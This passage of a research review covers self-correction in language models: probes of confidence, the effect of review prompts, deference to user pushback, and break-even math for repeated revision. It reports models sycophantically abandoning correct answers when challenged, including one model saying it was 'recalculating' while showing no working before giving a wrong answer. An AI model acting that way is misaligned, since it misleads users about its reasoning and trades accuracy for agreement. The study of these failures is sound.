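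Qwen's probe did slightly better (0.679). On MNLI, Gemma's probe reached 0.862, although stated confidence there was almost useless even for predicting the verdict (0.534). Predicting success is a different task on MNLI, because Gemma had only two other labels to choose from and picked the right one about 90% of the time after rejecting a wrong answer. A probe trained to predict success on trivia did little better than chance on MNLI, and one trained on MNLI did no better than chance on trivia, so there is no sign here of a general signal that a mistake is fixable.

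MNLI also shows the harm weaker judgment can do. Gemma rejected 45% of its right answers and then changed about 40% of those, so it lost almost a fifth of its right answers. It still gained overall because it fixed so many wrong ones.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also intervened on the model. On 1,000 trivia questions, they replaced Gemma's internal activations for the words of its answer with an average taken from other answers. The gap in measured doubt between right and wrong answers fell from 1.17 standard deviations to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in a single middle layer, recovered about 74% of the gap. Restoring them at two later positions recovered none of it, even though a probe could also read the verdict there.

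Erasing only the activations at the line break had no effect. Erasing them along with those at the last word of the answer did more damage than erasing the last word's activations alone, so Gemma seems to hold the same information in both places. Qwen showed a similar pattern. The researchers tested how these interventions affect the model's recognition of errors, but not whether the signal affects the success of a correction, so the 0.614 result remains a correlation.

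### What the model's confidence is about

In Gemma, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The probe may therefore reflect little more than the model's opinion.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models with up to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics and film questions and then judge their own answers. Lu found the pattern of activations that best separated right answers from wrong ones on average, then used it to compare right answers that a model had firmly rejected with wrong answers that it had firmly endorsed. In all eight tests that applied a pattern from one subject to the other, the wrong answers tended to score higher (AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87), although a measure of truth should score the right answers higher.

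This matters for self-correction because a model most needs help with wrong answers it rates as correct. Its ratings usually match the truth, so a probe that tracks only those ratings can look accurate on ordinary answers and still miss these mistakes. Lu deliberately selected cases where the two conflict, so the results don't show how common such cases are. Larger models might also behave differently.

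A model's confidence may also mostly reflect which questions are hard for all models. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were difficult and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. For Claude 3 Haiku on one general-knowledge set, the average judgment of all the models predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for its own repeated judgments. In mathematics, reasoning models' predictions sometimes seemed to reflect their own abilities, but these models were often solving the problem before saying whether they could.

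Such judgments can be crude even as a measure of difficulty. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam without solving them. They recognized the hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest were barely related to how well they did on them.

These results conflict less with Gemma's than they seem to. Before a model answers, it can base its assessment only on the question. To check whether their signal was just a measure of difficulty, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma answer each question 20 times and estimated how reliably it knew the answer. Even after they accounted for this estimate, the signal improved predictions of which answers Gemma would change and whether its final answers would be right.

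### Detecting, locating and correcting errors

Li separates self-correction into three abilities: detecting that a solution contains an error, locating the faulty step, and producing a correct solution. Li had three older models attempt 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then tested them on their incorrect solutions. Each model was asked to locate its error and then given that location as a hint, but Li reports no scores for locating errors.

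| | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Errors | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Errors detected | 17 (57%) | 137 (82%) | 15 (10%) |
| Errors fixed without a hint | 5 (17%) | 45 (27%) | 43 (29%) |
| Errors fixed with a hint | 8 (27%) | 26 (15%) | 19 (13%) |

Detecting errors and fixing them were only loosely related. GPT-3.5 detected eight times as large a share of its errors as Claude did, but fixed no more of them. Claude fixed 43 errors but had detected only 15, so at least 28 of its fixes were to answers it had judged correct when Li asked about them directly. It probably solved those problems again without first recognizing a mistake.

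Li says that the hints hurt all three models. This is less puzzling given that the models supplied the hints themselves, since a model that points to the wrong step will mislead itself. But DeepSeek fixed eight errors with the hints and five without.

A more serious weakness of the detection rates is that Li asked only about wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5 may therefore have been better than Claude at detecting errors, or just more inclined to call solutions wrong. To tell which, we would need to know how often each model rejected its right answers, as we do for Gemma.

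False alarms can make review do more harm than good. *MatSciBench* (2025) tested five models on materials science questions and found that review made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In 70% of the right-to-wrong changes, the main cause was the model criticizing a correct answer for a problem that wasn't there. The loss was largest on easy questions, at 2.6%, and smallest on hard ones, at 1.1%, probably because the models had more right answers to lose on easy questions.

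### Whether strong models are left with the hard errors

According to Li, DeepSeek's recovery rate is low because the errors that remain in strong models are deeper, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker models make more arithmetic mistakes, which rechecking can catch.

A more accurate model can correct a smaller share of its errors even if it is just as good at checking. Suppose a model makes 30 errors, ten of which are slips, and it fixes every slip on review. Its recovery rate is 33%. A better model avoids eight of those slips in the first place, so it makes 22 errors and fixes the two remaining slips, for a recovery rate of 9%.

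Li's own data offer little support for this explanation. DeepSeek made so few errors that its true recovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. Li also relied on the models to classify their own errors. By those labels, 63% of Claude's errors were deep, compared with 38% of GPT-3.5's, so Claude should have fixed a smaller share of its errors, but it fixed a slightly larger share. Gemma and Qwen don't fit the pattern either, since Gemma was more accurate on trivia and had the higher recovery rate.

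A better test is to give weak and strong models the same errors. Tsui (2025) did this in *Self-Correction Bench* by inserting errors into models' answers and letting the models continue. Two of the models were Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on long reasoning traces. After an error in a school arithmetic solution, the smaller model still reached the right answer 60% of the time and the larger one 92%. With real errors taken from other model-written solutions, the figures were 49% and 66%. If stronger models are better at correcting the same errors, a strong model's low recovery rate is more likely due to the kind of errors it still makes than to poor checking.

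Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because models also leave errors they can fix. Tsui tested 14 models without reasoning training and found that they often corrected an error in a user's message but not the same error in their own answer. However, when Tsui presented errors that models had actually made as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The errors they missed may have been too hard for them, although Tsui notes that this test can't prove it.

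### Self-knowledge without seeing the first answer

The Second Chance Game, the forced-change experiment in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, also tests whether models know their own answers. Researchers told the model, sometimes falsely, that its previous answer was incorrect. The model couldn't see that answer, so it had to work out what it would have said before it could reliably choose something else.

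Models change some answers whenever the wording of a prompt changes, so the experiment measured a baseline with a neutral message: "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers after this message and 60% after being told that it was wrong. The increase is 40 points, half of the 80 needed to reach a perfect 100%, so the model scores 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5, and most scored lower.

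A model could also raise its score without any self-knowledge, by guessing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices more erratic. Only three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini) had results that ruled out all these strategies on both multiple-choice sets. But picking at random from four options would change 75% of a model's answers even if it had no idea which ones it had chosen, and every model changed far fewer than that. The models also changed more answers when they had been unsure the first time.

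The same paper describes a Delegate Game, in which the model could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. Models were somewhat more likely to answer questions they had previously got right, but this correlation was never above 0.3 once the analysis controlled for visible signs of difficulty. Like students who trust an answer because it sounds familiar, models also relied on misleading cues. Several passed questions that asked for a number to the teammate, even though they did better than average on those.

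### Confidence after reasoning

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning before answering makes a model's confidence a better guide to whether its answer is right. They gave seven models more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once after reasoning step by step. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the option it chose.

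Reasoning made the models more accurate and also more confident, and their confidence rose most when the answer was wrong. This was partly because right answers started with higher probabilities and had less room to rise. But Fu and colleagues also examined just the questions where a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Its accuracy on those questions could not change, so any extra confidence was unjustified. The average gap between confidence and accuracy widened for all seven models, from 6 to 21 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7 to 9 for GPT-4o.

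Models probably become surer of an answer after reasoning about it because they predict each word from everything before it, including their own reasoning. Once a model has written an argument for option B, B becomes a very probable next word, whether or not the argument is sound. Fu and colleagues cite research in which people also became surer of answers they had explained, but in the geology experiments, writing justifications made no significant difference to students' confidence. When a model reasons before answering, a high log-probability may show mainly that the answer agrees with the reasoning.

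### Doubt in models and examinees

Both models and examinees tend to revise the answers they doubt. Gemma changed almost half of its wrong trivia answers, a far larger share than the students in the smaller geology experiment. But it found the right answer only about a third of the time, compared with about 60% for the students. The students had the advantage of choosing from a short list, whereas Gemma had to produce a name or a fact.

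Students could also doubt an answer and keep it because they had nothing better. Gemma was less able to do this because the last prompt restated its verdict and asked for the correct answer. This did little harm on the trivia questions, where most of the answers Gemma rejected were wrong.

Without such a prompt, models don't reliably act on low confidence. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) found that most models were more accurate when they reported higher confidence, but low confidence didn't consistently lead them to reason for longer. Some Anthropic models wrote less when they were confident, while several freely downloadable models wrote more.

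In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues distinguished doubting an answer from knowing a better one. They showed Gemma wrong answers that GPT-4o had written for 1,929 of the trivia questions. Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible answers and 2% of the irrelevant ones, compared with 59% of its own mistakes on the same questions. When it replaced GPT-4o's wrong answers, it gave the right one 83% to 89% of the time. It had already answered most of these questions correctly by itself, so it had a right answer available.

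## How a request to reconsider alters the answer

Gemma reviewed every answer because the researchers told it to, whereas examinees mostly return to answers they already doubt. The second pass gives a model a chance to find mistakes if it treats the prompt to reconsider as neutral, but it may change a correct answer if it treats the prompt as a sign that the answer is wrong.

### Telling examinees that changing pays

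In the closest experiments with people, researchers told examinees before an exam that changing answers tends to help. In *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt*, researchers gave this advice to a random 41 of 79 German medical students. These students changed an average of 4.8 answers and gained 1.8 marks, while the others changed 3.3 and gained 0.91.

Taken at face value, 1.5 extra changes brought almost one extra mark, so they were at least as good as the changes students made without encouragement. This doesn't support Ouyang and colleagues' suggestion that changes raise scores only because examinees are so cautious. But the difference in marks gained wasn't statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from a slight loss to an extra gain of nearly two marks.

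Earlier experiments disagreed even about whether students follow such advice. *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt* describes a 1972 study by Foote and Belinky in which instruction altered students' attitudes but had no significant effect on their answer changes or scores. Prinsell, Ramsey and Ramsey also found no relevant difference in 1994. However, Sutton reported in a 1982 dissertation that students made more changes after systematic instruction and had a net gain.

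Warnings against changing answers may have little effect on what students do. Geiger (1997), in *Educators warning about changing examination answers*, studied 150 undergraduates, 73% of whom had heard such a warning from an earlier instructor. These students viewed changing answers more negatively than the others did, but they changed answers just as much and benefited just as much from it. Geiger didn't randomly assign the warnings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

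All this advice applied to the whole exam and left students to decide which answers to doubt. A review prompt refers to one answer, as an invigilator would by pointing to it and asking whether the student is sure.

### When doubt is evidence

A student would have good reason to take the invigilator seriously. Suppose a student is 80% sure of an answer, and the invigilator queries 60% of wrong answers but only 20% of right ones. Once the invigilator queries this answer, the probability that it is right falls to

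(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 57%.

If the invigilator queries every answer, the probability stays at 80%, because the question no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

In the standard experiment, the researcher asks the model to reconsider every answer, but the model's input includes only one question at a time, so it doesn't show this. In ordinary conversations, people probably ask "Are you sure?" more often when something looks wrong, and a model trained on those conversations may treat the question as evidence that its answer is wrong. That could be sensible with a real user but still lower the model's score in an experiment.

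### Leading and neutral wording

Some review prompts suggest a mistake more strongly than others. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, suspected that many of the accuracy losses Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 came from telling the model to "find problems". They compared that instruction with a prompt that asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect, and with a more neutral one that asked the model to verify that the answer was the most appropriate. The table shows average accuracy across six sets of questions, with randomness in the models' word choice minimized.

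| Accuracy (%) | First answers | "Find problems" | Correct or incorrect | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |

When asked where you can find a snake in tall grass, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field". After the leading prompt, which told it to find problems with its answer, it noted that snakes also live in other places and switched to "tropical forest". It kept its answer after the neutral prompt. On questions about whether a sports scenario is plausible, its accuracy fell from 83% to 51% with the leading prompt but rose to 89% with the neutral one.

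The wording therefore explains most of these models' losses. With neutral wording, two extra calls produced an average gain of only about one point or less, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether using those calls for voting would have helped more. Qwen2.5-14B gained more on school arithmetic, rising from 74.5% to 86.2% even when told to find problems, but this probably had another cause. Its first answers had scored ten points below those of a much smaller Qwen model, which suggests that they had a fault that almost any second pass would fix.

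Liu and colleagues also studied temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model would call its answer correct with probability α. At temperature *T*, that probability becomes

α^(1/*T*) / (α^(1/*T*) + (1 − α)^(1/*T*)).

If α is 0.8, the model rejects its answer 20% of the time at temperature 1, about 6% of the time at 0.5, and almost never as the temperature approaches zero. A higher temperature therefore makes a model more likely to reject an answer it would usually accept.

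Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's self-correction got worse as the temperature rose, even when they held its first answers fixed. GPT-4 was much less affected. They noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to give its verdict before its reasons, while GPT-4 gave its reasons first. When the verdict came first, one randomly sampled word could commit the model to rejecting a right answer. This is a plausible explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways.

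### Asking "Are you sure?"

"Are you sure?" can work like a leading prompt even though it doesn't mention problems. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues found that it affected Llama-3-8B's confidence in much the same way as "You are wrong." Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, had already turned such questions into a standard test called FlipFlop. A simulated user gives a model a classification task, challenges its answer and, if the reply is unclear, asks it to confirm its choice. According to Saadat and Nemzer's summary in *Certainty robustness* (2026), models frequently changed their answers in this test, and the changes often lowered accuracy.

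Saadat and Nemzer gave four newer models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They followed each first answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate conversation, with "You are wrong!" The harm and recovery rates below come from their counts.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 131 | 169 | 133 | 73 |
| **After "Are you sure?"** | | | | |
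| Answers right | 132 | 174 | 67 | 79 |
| Harm rate | 7% | 1% | 54% | 8% |
| Recovery rate | 14% | 23% | 9% | 9% |
| **After "You are wrong!"** | | | | |
| Answers right | 49 | 166 | 114 | 77 |
| Harm rate | 71% | 8% | 23% | 19% |
| Recovery rate | 16% | 35% | 16% | 14% |

Claude's harm rate was ten times as high after the flat denial as after the question, but Claude fixed only one more mistake (11 instead of 10). If the denial had made Claude think harder, Claude should have fixed more mistakes. The extra changes look like deference to the user.

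GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, losing 72 right answers after the mild question and 30 after the denial. Some of the 72 may have been replies that hedged without restating an answer, the problem Laban and colleagues' confirmation step was meant to solve. Gemini's accuracy rose slightly after the question and fell slightly after the denial, so the effect of a challenge differs among current models.

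Small models can be much less selective. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested a Qwen model and a Llama model with several kinds of pushback. Their harm rates were 42% and 43%, while their recovery rates were 12.5% and 14%. Simply expressing doubt overturned more of Qwen's right answers than an appeal to authority or emotion, while the emotional appeal overturned the most in Llama.

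### Seeing the first answer

Other experiments suggest that models are too reluctant to change an answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found both this reluctance and an excessive readiness to change in the same model, Gemma 3 12B. They asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options.

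A second prompt allowed Gemma to change its answer. The prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice, attributed to another model, that agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no opinion. The researchers invented this adviser and its stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. They tested every question under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

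| Answers changed | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Opposing advice | 39.2% | 85.0% |

Gemma never changed its answer when that answer was visible and it received no opposing advice. When the answer was hidden and it received no advice, Gemma changed roughly 12% of its answers, because of randomness and small differences in the prompt. No human experiment can reproduce the hidden condition, since people remember what they answered.

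Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, even though the display contained no new facts about the city. In another test, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, and the researchers sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own, so it wasn't just copying what it saw. But it still kept about a quarter of the planted answers.

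When the researchers told Gemma that a different model had given the first answer, seeing that answer no longer made Gemma less likely to change it. It changed 33.2% of the answers it could see and 31.3% of the hidden ones. This is the best evidence that authorship matters, because only the stated source of the displayed answer differed. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed fewer answers when they could see them, but the researchers didn't repeat the authorship test on these models.

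In the same experiments, when Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average about 2.6 times as much as it should have. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. With the average overreaction, its confidence would fall to about 37%, and it would switch. Agreement moved its confidence only about 10% more than it should have.

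When its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched even if the prompt described the adviser as 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, unless its confidence in that answer was above about 77%. Showing the first answer made little difference for GPT-4o, which followed opposing advice 84% of the time with its answer visible and 88% with it hidden.

These results suggest why some second passes change almost no answers and others change almost all of them. When a second look is optional, the model keeps the answer it can see, but a hint of disagreement can lead it to change that answer. The format also gave Gemma little room to reason, because it had to reply with one fixed line, and it couldn't have worked out a latitude anyway.

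### The same error from another source

If models favor their own text, they should catch an error more readily when it seems to come from someone else. Chat software labels each part of a conversation as written by the user, the model, a tool or the system. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) used these labels to test this on nine models. They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and told the model to audit its work. In other runs, they also repeated the false step word for word under a different label.

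The table shows how often four of the models explicitly named and rejected the error in arithmetic problems. Each figure is based on 30 problems where the model had failed to point out the error without an audit.

| Where the error appeared | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the model's reasoning | 40% | 53% | 17% | 0% |
| Also in a user's message | 90% | 93% | 43% | 60% |
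| Also in a calculator's output | 87% | 90% | 43% | 3% |
| Also in a stored memory | 83% | 93% | 70% | 87% |

At least one outside label made a significant difference in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Repeating the error might have helped just by drawing attention to it, so the researchers also repeated it inside Qwen's own reasoning. That raised the rate only from 17% to 23%. Telling Qwen that its thoughts might contain errors lowered it to 3%.

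Naming an error is different from getting the answer right. When the error was only in its own reasoning, Qwen still reached the right final answer 77% of the time, and Llama did 70% of the time. Qwen usually didn't mention the false step. No label significantly changed either model's final accuracy. The memory label made Llama name the most errors, but Llama's final accuracy was lowest with that label, at 57%. The main result therefore shows that labels affect what a model says about a mistake, but not that pretending someone else wrote an answer makes self-correction work.

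A reverse test, more relevant to final answers, used arithmetic problems that Qwen had already solved correctly. Qwen adopted a false claim as its answer 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside. Adding one sentence that told Qwen to trust the memory containing the claim without checking it raised the rate for outside claims to 70%.

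Gemma gave outside advice too much weight, while Qwen rejected nearly all of it. The tasks may explain the difference, since Qwen could check 5 × 16 but Gemma couldn't check a city's latitude.

A model's attachment to its own text can also lead it to abandon a right first answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven leading models answer questions, then challenged their right answers with arguments for wrong options. The models gave up between 17.5% and 97.3% of those answers. When the researchers credited the argument to the challenged model itself, every model gave up more, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Longer arguments were no more effective on average.

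### New thought, deference and attachment

When asked to reconsider, a model may change its answer because it has reasoned through the question again or because it is deferring to the user. It may keep its answer because it favors text it has already written. Comparing accuracy before and after review doesn't show which of these happened. If a model corrects ten wrong answers and changes ten right answers to wrong ones, it may have reasoned well about some questions and deferred to the user on others, or it may have changed 20 answers at random.

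*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) used a better design to test 11 leading models. Each replay contained a question, the model's first answer, one line of pushback and a request to answer again. A control replay omitted only the pushback. The difference between the two revision rates measures the effect of the pushback, separate from the effect of having to answer twice.

The control makes a large difference for some models. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers with no pushback. Without the control, researchers would have attributed those changes to pushback from the user.

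In the arithmetic task, the model tracked two counters through several rounds and said whether one of them ended above or below a threshold. Huang and Zhang could then check whether a changed answer was correct and whether the reply contained new working, which they defined as at least three intermediate values.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly reconsidered its answers when challenged. When a fairly confident user stated the opposite answer, the pushback made it abandon wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. The gap was 65 points when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. New working appeared in 15% of its control replies, versus 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges. Of the replies with new working, 85% to 94% ended on the right answer.

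Haiku 4.5 mostly deferred to the user. Pushback from the fairly confident user made it abandon right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and it changed its answer in 98% of its replies that showed no new working. In one case, it had correctly followed 54 rounds, but after the pushback it wrote that it was recalculating, showed no working, and gave a new, wrong value.

Most of these models ran with extended reasoning off or nearly off, and they might defer less with it on. Also, the steps a model writes out may not be what determined its answer. The contrast still shows that the same request can lead one model to check its answer and another to give in.

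Models also defer to users on moral questions, where new working can't settle the matter. Claude Sonnet 5 judged it acceptable to clean a wound with water in all 21 of its initial answers, then called it wrong after a user said so. On these questions, a model's shift after an opposing opinion barely predicted its shift after a bare challenge. GPT-5 mini moved 38 points after the opinion but only 5 after the challenge, while Haiku 4.5 moved 13 and 22. A test that uses only one form of pushback therefore can't rank models by their general deference.

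Yes/no questions add another distortion. A consistent model that answers yes to "was the action wrong?" should answer no to "was it acceptable?", but under pushback, models often shifted towards answering no to both. This could affect results on BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions.

Huang and Zhang also planted different first answers in the conversation. When Sonnet 4.6 saw a full, correct derivation, pushback made it abandon the right answer only 4 to 6 points more often than in the control, compared with 17 to 32 points when it saw only the result. A derivation with an error in it also made the model more likely to keep a wrong answer after a bare challenge, though less reliably. A model may therefore keep an answer because of the derivation that accompanies it, even if it gives no special weight to its own text.

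These planted texts were all presented to the model as its own, so they can't show how much authorship matters. Kumaran and colleagues varied authorship but used questions that gave a model little new thinking to do. To separate all three explanations, an experimenter would need questions with known answers that the model can work out, a control condition without the pushback, and the same first answer credited sometimes to the model and sometimes to someone else.

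## When a second pass pays

To work out whether a second pass raises a score, we need only the accuracy of the first answers, the recovery rate and the harm rate, not the reasons the model changed its answers.

### The break-even point

Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the recovery rate and *h* the harm rate. A share 1 − *a* of the answers starts out wrong, and the second pass fixes a fraction *r* of those. A share *a* starts out right, and the second pass spoils a fraction *h* of those. Accuracy therefore changes by

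(1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

This is positive only when

*a* < *r* / (*r* + *h*).

The right-hand side is the break-even point. A model whose first-answer accuracy is above that point loses marks by revising. The table applies the rule to two models from Zhang's study and to the third-graders from the 2011 dispute.

| | Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Third-graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right (*a*) | 89.3% | 17.4% | 59.0% |
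| Recovery rate (*r*) | 35.0% | 35.0% | 16.9% |
| Harm rate (*h*) | 5.4% | 19.1% | 1.5% |
| Break-even point | 86.5% | 64.6% | 91.9% |
| Change in accuracy (points) | −1.1 | +25.5 | +6.1 |

The two Llama models fixed the same share of their mistakes, but only the smaller one started below its break-even point. The larger one started less than three points above its own, and would have gained rather than lost if its harm rate had been below 4.2%. The pupils fixed the smallest share of their mistakes but had the highest break-even point, because they hardly ever changed a right answer to a wrong one.

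Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same rule in another form. The recovery rate must exceed the harm rate multiplied by *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of first answers that are right. That multiplier is 3 when *a* is 75% and 19 when *a* is 95%. At 95%, a model that changes more than one in 19 of its right answers to wrong ones will lower its score even if it fixes every mistake.

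Results from two older models show how much starting accuracy matters. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured a "confidence level" (1 − *h*) and a "critique score" (*r*). On GSM8K, its figures give a break-even point of about 88% for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3.5 started below that and rose from 81.3% to 84.0%, while GPT-4 started above it and fell from 93.6% to 92.1%.

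Scores before and after review aren't enough to calculate a break-even point. GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers to 183 after review in Huang and colleagues' test on 200 arithmetic problems. As Reitich points out, it could have fixed none of its nine mistakes and changed eight right answers to wrong ones, or fixed all nine and changed 17 right answers to wrong ones.

### Recent models

A better model doesn't necessarily lose by revising, because its rates may be better too. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave 13 leading models 58 design problems about the computer systems that run language models. The models attempted each problem three times. On each attempt, a model chose one of four designs using a simulator with a planted flaw, then reviewed its choice. The rates below come from the published counts.

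| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 87.9% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Recovery rate | 66.7% | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Harm rate | 0.7% | 11.2% | 16.9% |
| Break-even point | 99.0% | 76.4% | 54.3% |
| Change in accuracy (points) | +7.5 | +12.1 | +1.1 |

Review raised the scores of 12 of the 13 models. Sol and Terra started with the same number of right answers, but Terra was close to its break-even point and gained almost nothing. Astra, the most accurate model, fixed two-thirds of its mistakes, which counts against Li's suggestion that the errors strong models still make are hard to correct.

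But this wasn't purely intrinsic self-correction. During the review, the models could open files they had skipped the first time, and they were prompted to name any simulator limitation that mattered. Some of the recovered answers probably came from reading more rather than from rethinking.

### Prompts that trade one rate for the other

A model's break-even point can vary with the prompt used to make it review its answer. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts on Llama-3-8B. One asked the question again, one encouraged confidence in the answer, and one told the model to look for errors. The break-even points and changes in accuracy can be calculated from the rates they report.

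| | Ask again | Encourage confidence | Look for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K (71.0% right at first)** | | | |
| Recovery rate | 44.9% | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Harm rate | 8.3% | 6.5% | 22.3% |
| Break-even point | 84.4% | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Change in accuracy (points) | +7.1 | +4.9 | −1.9 |
| **BoolQ (62.3% right at first)** | | | |
| Recovery rate | 29.8% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Harm rate | 14.0% | 3.9% | 45.4% |
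| Break-even point | 68.0% | 69.5% | 57.8% |
| Change in accuracy (points) | +2.5 | +0.9 | −4.8 |

The prompt to look for errors fixed the most mistakes on both tasks, but it was also the only prompt that lowered accuracy. On BoolQ, encouraging confidence gave a slightly higher break-even point than asking again but a smaller gain, because the model changed so few answers. The break-even point shows whether a second pass helps, but not by how much.

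The rates also depend on what else is in the prompt. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, and it broke 100 when the prompt also included material written by another model.

### Repeated rounds

If one round of review helps, a developer may want to run several. Suppose the two rates stay the same each time. If *a*ₜ is the accuracy after round *t*, then

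*a*ₜ = (1 − *h*)*a*ₜ₋₁ + *r*(1 − *a*ₜ₋₁).

The first term is the right answers that survive, and the second is the wrong answers that the model fixes. Accuracy stops changing when the model spoils as many answers as it fixes, which happens at the break-even point. Write *U* for that point, *r*/(*r* + *h*). Subtracting *U* from both sides gives

*a*ₜ − *U* = (1 − *r* − *h*)(*a*ₜ₋₁ − *U*).

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from the break-even point by 1 − *r* − *h*. After *t* rounds,

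*a*ₜ = *U* − (1 − *r* − *h*)ᵗ(*U* − *a*₀),

where *a*₀ is the accuracy of the first answers. With its measured rates, Llama-3.1-8B would go from 17.4% to 43.0%, 54.7% and 60.1%, and level off at 64.6%. Llama-3.1-70B would fall from 89.3% to 88.2% and 87.5%, and level off at 86.5%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it over five rounds. They predicted each accuracy curve from a single round, and the predictions closely matched the measurements on several models and tasks. They also varied the share of correct starting answers for Llama-3-8B between 0% and 100%, and accuracy moved towards the same value each time. When they asked "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, the model's accuracy fell towards its limit.

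According to the theory, no number of rounds can take a model past a limit that is often not very high. But that limit depends on how often the model spoils right answers and fixes wrong ones, and both prompts and training can change those rates. The limit would be 100% for any model that never spoiled a right answer and sometimes fixed a wrong one. They therefore go too far when they write that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction".

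### Whether the rates stay constant

The assumption of constant rates has some support. Yang and colleagues gave the model only its latest answer each time, so it had no record of how many rounds had passed. They checked the rates round by round for Llama-3-8B and found them nearly constant, but they published this check for only that model.

We would generally expect the recovery rate to fall with each round, because a model fixes its easiest mistakes first. Suppose a model has 40 wrong answers and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Twenty of the wrong answers are slips that it has a 50% chance of fixing in each round, and the other 20 are mistakes it can never fix. On average it fixes 10 of the 40 in the first round (25%), 5 of the remaining 30 in the second (17%) and 2.5 of the remaining 25 in the third (10%). A constant rate of 25% would leave about 17 wrong answers after three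 rounds, but this model would still have 22 or 23, and it could never get below 20.

The harm rate may fall for a similar reason, as the model loses its shakiest right answers first. A limit calculated from one round could therefore be too high or too low. The third-graders' rates imply that a second review would raise their average score from 65% to 70%, and that enough reviews would raise it to 92%. That limit is surely too high, because the pupils had already fixed the mistakes they noticed, and rereading can't teach them mathematics they don't know.

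Experiments with newer models also raise doubts. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tested two small Qwen models on six sets of problems, with up to three rounds of correction. Most of the improvement came in the first round. When researchers accepted every revision, Qwen3-8B's accuracy peaked after the second round and dipped slightly after the third. If the rates were constant, rising accuracy should keep rising towards its limit, although a dip this small could be chance.

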